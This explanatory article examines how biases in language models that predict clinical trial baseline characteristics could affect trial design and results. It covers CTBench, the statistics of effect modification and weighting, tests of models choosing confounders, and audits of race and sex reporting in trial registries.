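# How societal biases in language models can enter clinical trial design through predicted baseline characteristics

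## Baseline characteristics and the warning about bias

A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to people and measuring its effects. Before treatment starts, staff record facts about each participant, such as age, sex, race and blood pressure. These facts are called baseline characteristics, and they usually appear in Table 1 of the published report. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, can predict a trial's baseline characteristics from a description of its plan. The first group to set this task also warned that social biases in the models' predictions could enter trials and make the results less valid and less widely applicable. How seriously to take that warning depends largely on how trials use baseline characteristics.

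### What a trial records, and why

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment. For example, the ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart or blood-vessel disease or extra risk factors for it. The investigators randomly assigned about half of them to intensive treatment, which aimed to push glycated haemoglobin (a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months) below 6.0%. The other half got standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Hoogwerf, one of the investigators, recalled in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (2008) that intensive treatment was widely expected to bring a modest benefit or, at worst, none. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported 257 deaths in the intensive group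 and 203 in the standard group. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early, after about three and a half years.

ACCORD assigned patients to treatments at random, so the treatment itself is the most likely cause of the extra deaths among the aggressively treated patients. In an observational study, where doctors chose which patients to treat aggressively, those deaths might have occurred because the aggressively treated patients were sicker to begin with.

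*CTBench* (Neehal, Debopadhaya and colleagues, 2024) uses ACCORD as its sample trial and lists eleven baseline characteristics for it: age, gender, ethnicity, race, region of enrolment, previous cardiovascular events, glycated haemoglobin, blood pressure, cholesterol, triglycerides (a type of blood fat) and duration of diabetes. Investigators collect these data partly to show whom they studied. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, explains that the baseline table shows who joined a trial, whereas the eligibility criteria only determine who could. ACCORD's patients were 62 years old on average and had had diabetes for about ten years; 38% were women, and 35% had already had a cardiovascular event. A doctor whose patient is 45 and was diagnosed last month has reason to wonder whether ACCORD's result applies. Hoogwerf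 mentions an analysis of another trial, in US veterans, which hinted that intensive treatment may have helped people with a shorter history of diabetes and harmed those with a longer one.

The same table lets readers check the balance between the groups. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk*, went back to the data of 9,848 ACCORD participants and set the two groups side by side. Some of their rows:

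| Characteristic before treatment | Standard group | Intensive group |
|---|---|---|
| Age, years (mean) | 62.8 | 62.7 |
| Women | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| White | 62.8% | 62.6% |
| Black | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| History of cardiovascular disease | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| Systolic blood pressure, mmHg (mean) | 136.4 | 136.2 |

The groups are very similar, as a random draw tends to make them when thousands of people take part. In a small trial, one group can easily end up older or sicker by chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends against running significance tests on baseline differences, because such a test assesses whether chance could have produced the difference, and if nobody has tampered with the draw, we already know that it did. It is more useful to consider whether the difference is large and whether the characteristic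 matters for the outcome.

Baseline characteristics are also used in the analysis. Older patients die more often than younger ones whatever their treatment, and that variation makes the effect of the treatment harder to see. A statistician can adjust for age, which roughly means comparing treated and untreated people of similar age and then combining the comparisons. In a randomised trial, this mainly makes the estimate more precise. Adjustment matters much more in an observational study because it has to correct for systematic differences between the groups that random assignment would have prevented, and adjusting for a badly chosen variable can itself distort the estimate.

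Investigators should name the variables for adjustment in the protocol, the trial's written plan, before they see any results. Otherwise they could try different sets of variables until they got a result they liked. They also need to decide early what to measure, because some measurements can't be made later, such as a participant's blood pressure before taking the drug. Neehal and colleagues note that general guidance exists, but that most of the relevant variables depend on the particular study and on the investigators' judgement. They propose using a language model to aid that judgement.

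### How a language model comes in

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The model replies to a user's prompt piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. For a trial like ACCORD, the prompt contains the title, summary, eligibility criteria, conditions under study, main outcomes and treatments, and ends with a request for the baseline characteristics. The prompt may also include a few earlier trials with their baseline characteristics filled in, as examples.

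The model learned from text that people wrote, so it also picks up their habits. If descriptions of heart attacks in that text mostly feature men, the model is likely to continue a sentence about a heart attack with "a man", whatever the true proportion of men among patients. Societal bias here means a systematic skew in a model's output that follows stereotypes or past neglect of a social group. A single wrong estimate, such as a mean age of 58 for ACCORD's patients, is an ordinary mistake, but overestimating the proportion of men in one heart trial after another is a bias.

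A model's prediction can be accurate for past trials but still misrepresent the wider patient population. For example, a model asked about a trial like ACCORD might predict that 38% of the participants will be women, which would be correct for ACCORD. But that figure may not hold for all people with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, because past trials did not necessarily enrol a representative sample of them.

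### Two kinds of prediction

"Predicting baseline characteristics" can mean predicting either a variable list or a cohort profile, and the table above contains both. The variable list is the left-hand column, which names the characteristics that the staff will record. A cohort profile is meant to give the numbers in advance, as expected values of those characteristics, such as 38% women and a mean age of 62.

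CTBench requires models to produce only a list of baseline variables. *Are Large Language Models Effective in Clinical Trial Design?* (Neehal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, includes an example response. For a trial of a new insulin formulation, Meta's Llama 3 listed nineteen variables, including age, sex, race, waist circumference, several cholesterol measures and history of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina). The response gives no percentages or averages, so it lists race as a variable without predicting the racial makeup of the participants.

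In most experiments on stereotypes in medical language models, by contrast, the model invents or describes patients, so the findings are relevant to the cohort profile. Applying them to variable lists requires further argument, because the two can be wrong in different ways. A cohort profile can have the wrong numbers, such as too few women, too many Black patients, or ages that are too low. A variable list contains no such numbers, but it can omit a characteristic that matters more for one group than for another, or define a characteristic badly.

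ACCORD offers mild examples of both. Song and colleagues' table has rows for education, so the investigators must have collected it, but education is missing from the eleven variables in CTBench. A model that learned from such lists would have little basis for suggesting it. The CTBench list also separates race from ethnicity, and its label for ethnicity refers to US government categories, whereas Song and colleagues count "Hispanic" as a race. These choices need not reflect prejudice, but they show that a list of variable names can look purely technical and still involve decisions about social groups.

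### The warning

The original warning is a three-sentence paragraph in the limitations section of the 2024 paper. Neehal and colleagues write that societal biases in language models "can potentially be transferred to clinical trials" through the predicted baseline characteristics. They say this could skew the description of the people in a study, bias its results and limit how widely they apply. They add that the trials' validity could suffer, so that their results would not reflect the broader population. The paragraph gives no example or evidence, and it doesn't explain how a list of variable names would have these effects. The paper ends with a checklist of the sort that machine-learning conferences ask researchers to complete. It has a question about possible negative effects on society, and the answer refers to this section. The paragraph is probably best read as a conscientious reply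 to that question rather than as a finding.

The warning also conflates two problems that trial methodologists keep separate. A trial might measure the treatment's effect wrongly in the people it studied, or it might measure the effect correctly in people who differ from the patients a doctor will later treat. The choice of participants mostly raises the second problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that eligibility criteria don't affect a trial's internal validity, because investigators apply them before randomisation, but are central to its external validity. If a skewed prediction led a team to enrol too few women, the comparison between the treatment and control groups would still be fair.

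In 2025, Neehal and colleagues made their warning more specific. They named the sensitive characteristics (race, ethnicity, age and gender) and traced the risk of bias to the older trials in their own dataset. Some of these trials may define such characteristics in ways that no longer meet current requirements. Others may have enrolled unrepresentative participants, which the team calls a historical problem in the field.

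Past trials can pass on their faults in two ways. In some of the tests, the prompt includes three past trials as examples, and a model that imitates them well will imitate their faults too. The benchmark also uses past trials as its answer key, scoring a model by how closely its suggestions match what the real trial recorded. A model would therefore lose marks for proposing a sensible variable that the original investigators had neglected, and a high score could partly reflect skill at repeating old omissions. The second problem seems more troublesome, since a developer can quickly change the examples in a prompt, while a faulty answer key misleads everyone who uses the score to choose a model.

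In the 2024 paper, the suspected source of bias was the language model and what it had learned in training. In the 2025 paper, it is mainly the record of past trials, which would be a problem even for an unbiased model. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), a test of language models on the design of early dose-finding trials, has since raised the same concern about trial records. It draws on the same US registry, and its responsible-use statement cautions that the benchmark may inherit the records' "selection and documentation biases".

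Neither of the two papers by Neehal and colleagues measured bias. Both count matches between a model's list and a trial's list, and omitting "race" lowers that count as much as omitting "triglycerides". The 2025 paper breaks its scores down by disease, but this breakdown cannot show whether the models serve some groups of patients worse than others. The team leaves methods for detecting and reducing bias, and human review of the sensitive characteristics, to future work.

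### From a skewed source to a misleading result

The warning describes a sequence of events, each of which has to happen for the harm to follow by this route. In a hypothetical case, a team is planning a diabetes trial for a patient population that is half women.

1. The sources are skewed. Past diabetes trials enrolled mostly men, or the wider body of medical writing treats the typical patient as a man.
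2. The prediction is skewed as well. The model returns a cohort profile with 35% women, or a variable list without the characteristics that matter mainly for women, such as menopausal status.
3. The designers accept it. Nobody on the team compares the 35% with figures on real patients, or notices the gap in the list.
4. The trial changes as a result. The team sets its recruitment targets by the profile, or never collects the missing variable. A wrong number that stays in a planning document and affects no decision does no harm.
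5. The result misleads. The treatment works differently in women, and the trial has enrolled too few of them, or recorded too little about them, for its overall answer to hold for the patients who will take the drug.

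## The statistical reasoning: how a skewed prediction could change a trial's result

In the hypothetical diabetes trial, the team accepted a skewed prediction. The damage to the result depends on what the team had asked the model for. A skewed cohort profile is more serious than a skewed variable list because it can influence who the participants are, while the list determines what the investigators will know about them.

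### What a faulty variable list costs

Suppose the list omits menopausal status and staff never ask about it. The trial still enrols the same women, and its estimate of the treatment's average effect does not change. But the investigators cannot report what share of the women had gone through menopause, compare it with the share among patients outside the trial, or examine whether the treatment worked less well after menopause.

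Leaving out a baseline characteristic may also make the estimated effect less precise. If the outcome is blood pressure after six months, and its correlation with blood pressure at the start is 0.5, adjusting for the starting value removes about a quarter of the variance of the estimated effect. Without the starting value, a trial would need about a third more participants to be equally precise. Sex or race will usually predict the outcome less strongly than an earlier measurement of the same thing, so leaving them out reduces precision less.

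A list can also include the right characteristic but define it badly. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) describes how to apply a trial's result to a wider population. This requires assuming that the trial and the population data measure each characteristic in the same way. That assumption can easily fail for race. If a trial's data treat "Hispanic" as a race while the population figures count it separately, the shares for each race are not comparable. Crude categories cause a similar problem. If staff record only whether someone is over 65, a trial of 67-year-olds looks the same as a clinic population of 85-year-olds.

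### Where a cohort profile enters the plan

Planners make several decisions on the basis of the patients they expect, and a cohort profile could influence any of them.

Eligibility rules are the most obvious case. A team that predicts an average patient age of 58 may set an upper age limit of 70 and expect to exclude few people. Rules can also change the balance between groups without barring either group. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* (2021) applied the entry rules of an Alzheimer's drug trial to patient records from Florida. Of 2,048 patients, 782 qualified. The rules admitted 41% of the women but only 32% of the men, so women made up 70.1% of those who qualified, compared with 64.5% of all the patients.

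However, the prompts that Neehal and colleagues used already contain the eligibility criteria, so a prediction made this way can affect those criteria only if the team goes back and revises them.

Recruitment happens later and is more vulnerable to errors in the predicted profile. If the profile gives 35% women, a team that has enrolled 35% women will think it is on target and see no reason to look harder for more. A wrong profile can also skew the choice of hospitals. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) mentions designs in which investigators select a representative set of sites. To do this, they need figures on the target population, the patients to whom the result should apply. If they use a model's guess instead, even a careful selection would reproduce the model's error.

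A profile may also affect stratification, which means randomising separately within groups such as men and women so that both trial arms get a similar mix. A team that expects few women may not stratify by sex. The harm is probably small, since under ordinary randomisation any imbalance is as likely to favour one arm as the other.

Finally, planners can use the profile to calculate how many participants they need. A skewed profile can make that number wrong even if the trial later enrols a representative group.

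### How the mix of participants changes the average effect

An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size of a treatment's effect depends. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, a trial's average effect departs from the average effect in the target population when the two differ in their mix of effect modifiers. For a characteristic that divides people into groups, the size of the error is easy to work out. The trial's average is each group's effect multiplied by its share of the trial, added up over the groups. The target population's average uses the population shares instead. Subtracting one from the other gives:

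error = sum over all groups of (trial share − target share) × effect in that group

A hypothetical treatment lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in men and 4 in women. Half of the target population are women, but 90% of the trial's participants are men.

| Group | Share of trial | Share of target population | Benefit (points) | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
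| Men | 90% | 50% | 10 | +4.0 |
| Women | 10% | 50% | 4 | −1.6 |

The true average benefit in the population is 7.0 points. The trial's average is 9.4, which is 2.4 points too high, even though the trial may have measured the effect correctly in every participant.

With two groups, the sum reduces to the gap in shares times the gap in effects, here 0.4 × 6. If either gap is zero, so is the error. An unrepresentative trial with 90% men still gives the correct average of 7 points if the treatment lowers risk by 7 points in both sexes. The error also shrinks as the skew becomes milder. If the team in the hypothetical diabetes trial enrolled to match the profile with 35% women, the average would be 7.9 points instead of 7.0. More generally, Degtiar and Rose state that differences between participants and other patients cause bias when people's chances of joining the trial are correlated with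 the treatment's effect on them.

This assumes that women in the trial respond to the treatment as women outside it do. The assumption fails if, for example, the women who volunteer are younger than most female patients and the effect also depends on age. The formula must then use groups defined by both sex and age.

An average benefit of 7.0 points is also not much use to a woman whose expected benefit is 4. She needs an estimate for women, and its precision depends on how many women took part. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. A trial of 1,000 participants has 500 women if it is balanced and 100 if it is 90% male, so the standard error for women is √5, or about 2.2, times larger in the mostly male trial. If 30% of untreated women and 26% of treated women have a heart attack, the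 95% confidence interval for the benefit in women would run from about −4 to 12 percentage points with 500 women, and from about −14 to 22 with 100.

Even the balanced trial would not show clearly that the treatment helps women. A representative sample removes the error in the average effect but does not guarantee a usable estimate for each group. Nguyen and colleagues note that trials usually lack the power to investigate effect modification. When it is unclear whether a characteristic modifies the effect, they recommend assuming that it does when estimating the effect in the target population.

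### Repairing a skewed trial

If staff recorded each participant's sex, an analyst can correct the average afterwards by weighting each sex to match its share of the population. Each woman in the male-dominated trial gets a weight of 5 (50% of the population divided by 10% of the trial) and each man gets about 0.56, which brings the average back to 7.0. The corrected average is less precise than one from a balanced trial of the same size, because half of the total weight goes to only 100 women. If untreated men also have a 30% risk, its standard error is about 4.7 points, against 2.8 in the balanced trial.

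A variable list matters most for this repair. Degtiar and Rose list several conditions for it, including that investigators have measured every effect modifier whose distribution differs between the trial and the target population, and that every relevant kind of patient had some chance of being in the study. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, enrolled only men who had had a heart attack, so no weighting of its data can estimate a treatment effect in women.

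Missing information about the population is less of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method for cases where the trial recorded an effect modifier but its frequency among patients at large is unknown. The analyst tries a range of plausible frequencies and reports how much the estimated effect changes. In the example above, if women might make up anywhere from 30% to 70% of patients, the average benefit lies between 8.2 and 5.8 points, before allowing for chance. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate the method on an HIV drug trial, extending its result to people diagnosed with HIV in the US in 2006. The method needs trial data on the characteristic to estimate how the effect varies with it, so it can't be used if a model's list leaves the characteristic out and nobody notices.

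### A trial that is too small for the patients it enrols

A wrong profile can also harm a trial whose enrolment is not skewed. Suppose that 20% of untreated men and 12% of untreated women would have a heart attack during the trial, and that the treatment cuts the risk by a quarter in both sexes, to 15% and 9%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power), using the usual two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

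The team expects 90% of participants to be men, so it calculates an overall risk of 19.2% without treatment and 14.4% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 950 people per arm. The trial then enrols as many women as men. The overall risks are now 16% and 12%, and detecting this smaller difference takes about 1,180 people per arm. Because the team overestimated the share of men and planned for only 950, the power drops from 80% to about 71%, and the chance of missing a real benefit rises from 20% to about 29%.

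A team that takes its expected risk directly from an earlier trial would not use the profile to estimate it, although the earlier trial may have had the same skew. Investigators can also monitor the overall number of heart attacks during the trial and extend recruitment if there are too few. If the profile instead makes patients look healthier than they are, the trial ends up larger and more expensive than necessary, but does not lack power.

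Whether sex modifies the treatment's effect in this example depends on the scale, so a claim that it does not needs to specify which scale is meant. The treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in both sexes, but it prevents 5 heart attacks per 100 men and 3 per 100 women because men start from a higher risk. A trial with 90% men would therefore report the correct relative reduction but an average absolute benefit of 4.8 heart attacks prevented per 100 people, compared with 4.0 in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

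### Does randomisation answer the warning?

An obvious objection to the warning from Neehal and colleagues is that a list of variables does not determine who enrols, and randomisation keeps the comparison between the arms fair whoever joins.

The 2024 paper warns of "biased clinical results", but it is hard to see how a missing row in a baseline table could bias the main comparison between two randomised groups. The omission could make the estimate less precise and hide how unusual the participants were. Biased results would probably require someone to act on the cohort profile, or a study that does not rely on randomisation alone to make its groups comparable.

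Some comparisons within a randomised trial are not randomised, because chance determines who is assigned to a treatment but not who keeps taking it or drops out. If women leave the treatment arm more often because of side effects, the people who remain in the two arms may differ. Correcting for this requires baseline data on whatever predicts dropping out.

In the placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project, for example, mortality differed by 13.1 percentage points between participants who took their pills as instructed and those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the gap presumably reflected differences between the people in the two groups. In 1980, the original analysts adjusted for the characteristics they thought relevant, and a gap of 9.4 points remained. *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) reports that later analyses reduced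 it to 2.5 points with a better choice of variables and better statistical methods. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the variables alone.

An unrepresentative randomised trial can be a worse guide than an observational study to how a treatment will work in patients outside the trial. Degtiar and Rose cite evidence that the bias from an unrepresentative sample can exceed the bias from not randomising.

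### Why observational studies are more exposed

Neehal and colleagues present their task as useful for observational studies too, although their benchmark contains only randomised trials. An observational study's main result depends on adjusting for confounders, which are characteristics that influence both who gets the treatment and how patients fare.

Income can be a confounder. For example, a drug might have no effect on a disease that kills 20% of poor patients and 10% of everyone else. If the drug is expensive, poor patients might make up only 20% of those who take it, compared with 50% of those who don't. Then 12% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients would die, and the drug would seem to save 3 lives per 100 patients. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each income group would show no benefit. If a model's list leaves out income and the investigators never collect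 it, they cannot make that comparison, and enrolling more patients only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Large health databases can partly make up for confounders that nobody recorded. *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* (2025) describes a method that searches thousands of diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures for proxies. For example, missed appointments might partly stand in for poverty. The method always keeps the confounders investigators already know about, so a good initial list still helps.

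Adjusting for every variable that comes to mind can also distort a result, a problem called over-adjustment. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure a year later will make the drug look useless, because the comparison removes the change that prevents the strokes. In principle, adjusting only for baseline characteristics avoids this, since a treatment cannot affect what staff measured before it began. In medical records, however, a patient's first recorded blood pressure may come after years on the drug.

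Adjusting for some variables can mislead even when they predate the treatment. For example, adjusting for a collider, a variable that two others influence, can create an association between those two where none existed. *CausalKnowledgeTrace* (2026) points out that selecting variables by statistical methods alone cannot distinguish confounders from colliders or from steps between treatment and outcome. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (2026) recommends using subject knowledge to choose variables, where appropriate with a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables influence others.

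### Tests of models choosing confounders

Huntington-Klein and Murray tested whether language models have the necessary subject knowledge. They used the Coronary Drug Project because experts had repeatedly debated its confounders. They asked three models from 2024 about 172 variables, including 60 that no expert had selected. One of the better combinations of model and prompt was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with separate questions about each variable's link to pill-taking and to death. It correctly labelled 80–86% of the experts' confounders, but it also labelled 65–74% of the variables that experts had rejected as confounders. Reordering the multiple-choice options changed Claude's answers for 37% of variables and GPT-4o's for 66%.

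Which confounders the models identified is more relevant to bias. When asked directly, the models largely reproduced the confounders from the 1980 analysis, and answers from two of them suggested that their training data included that analysis or commentary on it. Experts added more variables in 2024, including education, occupation and employment status, and the models labelled only 53–63% of these additions as confounders. A model that reproduces the old list more reliably than the additions would tend to repeat the old list's neglect of social circumstances, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

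Newer models miss fewer of the relevant variables. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) gave models data from an HIV trial with 24 candidate variables and compared the confounders they chose with those chosen by experts. The analysis estimated how much of the treatment's benefit came through a rise in immune cells after 20 weeks. It had to adjust for confounders because the trial had randomised the drugs but not the cell counts. The experts had chosen ten, including race, gender and age. GPT-5.4 found 88% of these on average. Its precision, the share of its suggestions that the experts had also chosen, was 57%, compared with about 42% expected from picking at random. It chose both variables that Li and Wei considered essential, the initial cell count and previous HIV treatment, in about nine runs out of ten. The average does not show whether the model missed race or gender. The model also chose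 from variables already in the data, which is easier than thinking of one that nobody has recorded.

*General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis* (Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk, 2026) tested language models on the harder task of listing confounders from scratch. The reference list was 28 confounders from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89% of them with 43% precision, and Gemini 3 found 43% of them. A specialised tool that looks up regulatory documents also found 89%, and it included none of the variables IQWiG had ruled out. All three researchers work for a company in this business, and they don't state in the abstract whether the tool could look up IQWiG's own list. One of the suggestions counted as an error for Claude was insurance status. That could be a sensible suggestion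 in a country where insurance determines who gets an expensive drug, so some of the low precision may reflect the use of a German reference list.

Other studies give more support for using models as assistants. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025) reports that model-based agents uncovered unrecognised confounding in real medical datasets and narrowed the confidence intervals. Finding confounders that people had missed is what such a tool should do, but the narrower intervals are weaker evidence that it works, because an estimate can be precise and still biased. In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared causal diagrams from six models with experts' diagrams for two studies, one of 3,856 first-time mothers and one of 71 children on life support. They conclude that the models work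 much better as sources of approximate diagrams, which researchers then refine with patient data, than as sources of exact ones.

The clearest sign of a socially patterned omission comes from *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed* (Aziz and Brookhart, 2025). Aziz and Brookhart had GPT-4o and o1, both models from 2024, draw 15 causal diagrams for a hypothetical study of whether statins prevent cardiovascular disease, then checked each diagram for the seven characteristics in a common risk score. Cholesterol was missing from six diagrams and gender from two, but race was missing from all 15, under every style of prompt. They expect the omission of race to bias results, given the well-documented disparities in heart disease.

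That conclusion depends partly on using a risk score as the standard for comparison. A risk score contains predictors of disease, and a predictor is a confounder only if it is also linked to who gets statins. Race may well be, through unequal access to care, but if a diagram already includes income and the other routes by which race affects treatment and health, adding race might change little. Some of the diagrams included income or social status. The omission may also be specific to causal diagrams, since Llama 3 listed race when asked for the baseline characteristics of an insulin trial. Trial reports routinely have a row for race, and a model that imitates them can include that row without accounting for how race relates to the outcome.

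## What trial records and training text contain

Many trial reports list participants' race, but far from all do, and very few list income or education. Researchers have audited thousands of trial records for what they contain and who took part. Others have counted how often web text mentions a social group near the name of a disease. Models learn from both trial records and web text, and developers also use past trials as examples in prompts and as the correct answers in benchmarks.

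### What investigators report

Neehal and colleagues took the trials in their benchmark from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of clinical studies. Investigators fill in the records themselves and have a lot of freedom in how they describe participants. Cahan and Anand (2017), in *Second thoughts on the final rule*, examined the database as it stood in September 2015, when 16,660 trials had posted baseline data. They counted 8,161 different variables, and 85% of these appeared in a single trial. Age alone came in 178 formats. Beyond a few standard items, hardly any characteristic turned up often:

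| Baseline characteristic | Share of trials reporting it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 98% |
| Age | 93% |
| Region of enrolment | 56% |
| Race or ethnicity, in the investigators' own categories | 13% |
| Race, in the US government's categories | 8% |
| Ethnicity, in the US government's categories | 6% |
| Weight | 4% |
| Glycated haemoglobin | 1% |
| Systolic blood pressure | under 1% |

The sample covers every disease, so nobody would expect glycated haemoglobin in most of the records. The figure for weight is more surprising.

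Investigators often measured more baseline characteristics than they entered in the trial registry. When Cahan and Anand compared 30 registry records with the matching journal articles, the articles reported an average of 13.6 baseline characteristics and the records 6.6. If a benchmark scores a model against the registry record, the model can lose marks for predicting a variable that the trial team measured and even published. Education in the ACCORD trial may be an example.

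Later audits found much better reporting of race and ethnicity. *Racial and Ethnic Diversity in Clinical Studies Reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, 2009-2024* (Aziz, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) covers 58,163 studies with posted results. Only 7.4% of the studies from 2013 reported both race and ethnicity, compared with 54.6% of those from 2024. Over the whole period, though, 44.8% reported neither, and a model trained on the registry learns from the old records as well as the new ones. Aziz and colleagues also found that observational studies, where such data matter more, were less likely than trials to report race and ethnicity.

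Reporting also improved in trials run entirely in the United States. Turner, Steinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials*, analysed 20,692 of these trials and found some information on race or ethnicity in 43%. This share rose from 26% for trials from 2008 to 91% for those from 2018. The 2018 figure may be too high, because it covers only the 213 trials that had posted results by March 2020, when the data end, and teams that post results quickly may also fill in the form more completely. Of the trials registered since late 2007, 98% reported participants' sex.

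Reporting also varies a lot by disease. *Examining the Representation of Minority Race and Ethnicity Groups*, a review of 1,068 breast cancer trials published from 2012 to 2022, found that 73.5% reported race or ethnicity. In *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials* (2026), almost half of 71 published trials reported neither. The rate was lowest in *An Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health in Atrial Fibrillation Research*, where only 32% of 240 randomised trials on this common heart rhythm disorder reported race. Trials from 2024 were no more likely to do so than trials from 2014. If a developer picked three of these atrial fibrillation trials at random as examples for a prompt, there would be almost a one-in-three chance that none reported race.

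Tr reports rarely describe participants' social circumstances. Unger (2026), in *Reporting of Rurality, Deprivation, and Socioeconomic Characteristics in Cancer Clinical Trials*, reviewed 441 randomised US cancer trials published in leading journals between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, 94% of the trials reported race or ethnicity. Across all 441, however, two reported education, one reported insurance, and none reported income, rural residence or the deprivation of participants' home areas. A model that learned what a baseline table looks like from these articles would have no examples with a row for income.

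Other sources sometimes contain such information. *Identifying underrepresented groups in oncology clinical trials using routinely collected data* (2026) compared participants in English bladder cancer trials with hospital patients treated for the same disease. People from the most deprived areas were under-represented in the trials.

### Who takes part

To judge whether a trial has too few members of a group, we need to know how common that group is among patients. The participation-to-prevalence ratio puts the two figures together:

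ratio = group's share of trial participants ÷ group's share of patients

A ratio of 1 means the group takes part in proportion to its share of patients. Researchers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as under-representation.

Systemic sclerosis hardens the skin and can damage internal organs. *Racial and ethnic representation in systemic sclerosis clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kim and Price, 2025) reports that Black people made up 4.9% of trial participants whose race was known, compared with 12.4% of the US population, a ratio of 0.40. The participation-to-prevalence ratio would instead use the Black share of patients with the disease. If that share were 20%, the ratio would be about 0.25. Many audits use census figures for the whole population, probably because nobody has good counts of patients by race for most diseases.

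Cancer is an exception, since US cancer registries record new cases by sex, age, race and ethnicity. In *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments*, Cheng, Li and Mao (2026) used these registries to assess 329 trials that supported US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals between 2018 and 2024. The trials had almost 165,000 participants. They divided each group's share of participants by its share of new cases, which is the same ratio with incidence in place of prevalence. The ratio was 0.83 for women, 0.86 for people aged 65 or over, 0.50 for Hispanic patients and 0.26 for Black patients.

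These ratios don't translate directly into errors in a trial's result. If half of the patients with a cancer are women and 12% are Black, a trial at Cheng and colleagues' ratios would have 41.5% women and about 3% Black participants, so both groups would fall short by about 9 percentage points. If the treatment's benefit differs as much between women and men as it does between Black patients and all others, the two shortfalls distort the average effect about equally, even though the ratio for Black patients is much lower.

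The low ratio for Black patients makes the estimate for that group much less precise. A trial of 1,000 people would include 415 women but only 31 Black patients, instead of the 120 in a proportionate sample. As a result, the standard error would be about twice as large for Black patients, but only a tenth larger for women.

### How much depends on geography

The ratio of 0.26 compares trials from around the world with patients in the United States. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, about 80% of the participants in the trials behind that year's cancer approvals were outside the US. A trial that recruits mostly in Europe and East Asia will have few Black participants even if every hospital enrols a representative sample of its own patients.

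Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, found a clear link between location and enrolment. In trials that recruited only in the United States, Black people made up an average of 17.7% of participants, compared with 13.7% of the US population. A model that reproduced the average of all FDA trials would therefore predict too few Black participants for a trial in American hospitals, and the team might set a recruitment target lower than similar trials had achieved.

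Of the 341 trials, only 6% had enough participants from each of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. A small trial can meet Zaaijer and Groen's standard while falling well short of the census figure, because the shortfall may not be statistically significant. But the standard is too strict for trials of diseases that mainly affect one group, because their racial and ethnic makeup ought to differ from the census figures.

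Other kinds of trial show a different pattern. In the US trials that Turner and colleagues studied, the median share of Black participants was 10.0%, not significantly below the census figure of 12.6%, although one trial in five had no Black participants. The shortfall was larger for Hispanic people, whose median share was 6.0% against 16.3% of the population. *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity*, a study of 363 children's trials with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, found that minority groups were over-represented. Many sets of trials under-represent minorities, but a model's skew will depend on which trials it learned from or received as examples.

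Giving a model only recent trials as examples would not necessarily make its predictions more representative. *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials* (Hirano, Hanada and Maeda, 2026) reports that the White share of participants behind FDA cancer approvals fell from 83.2% in 2013–2016 to 68.9% in 2021–2024. This fall does not necessarily reflect better access for American minorities. A separate analysis of 1,385 cancer trials over 30 years, which the oncologist Rahman Olusoji discussed in AJMC's *What 30 Years of Oncology Trial Data Reveal About Racial Representation* (2026), attributes most of the apparent progress to growing enrolment in Asia. HealthTree's *Study Reveals 30-Year Trends in Cancer Clinical Trial Diversity* (2026) reports from the same analysis that, excluding participants in Asia, the average share of Black participants per trial fell from 6.8% in the first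 decade to 1.5% in the last.

### Categories that go out of date

An old trial can also be a poor guide because the official categories for race and ethnicity have changed since it was run. For decades, the US government's standard treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, with a question separate from race. A revision in March 2024 merged the two questions and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the previous standard had counted as White. A model that imitates older trials would keep suggesting separate rows for race and ethnicity, like those in the benchmark's list for ACCORD.

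Investigators did not apply even the old standard consistently. Cahan and Anand found more trials that used their own categories of race or ethnicity than trials that used the official ones. Of the 785 breast cancer trials that reported race or ethnicity, only 130 followed the American Medical Association's guidance for reporting it.

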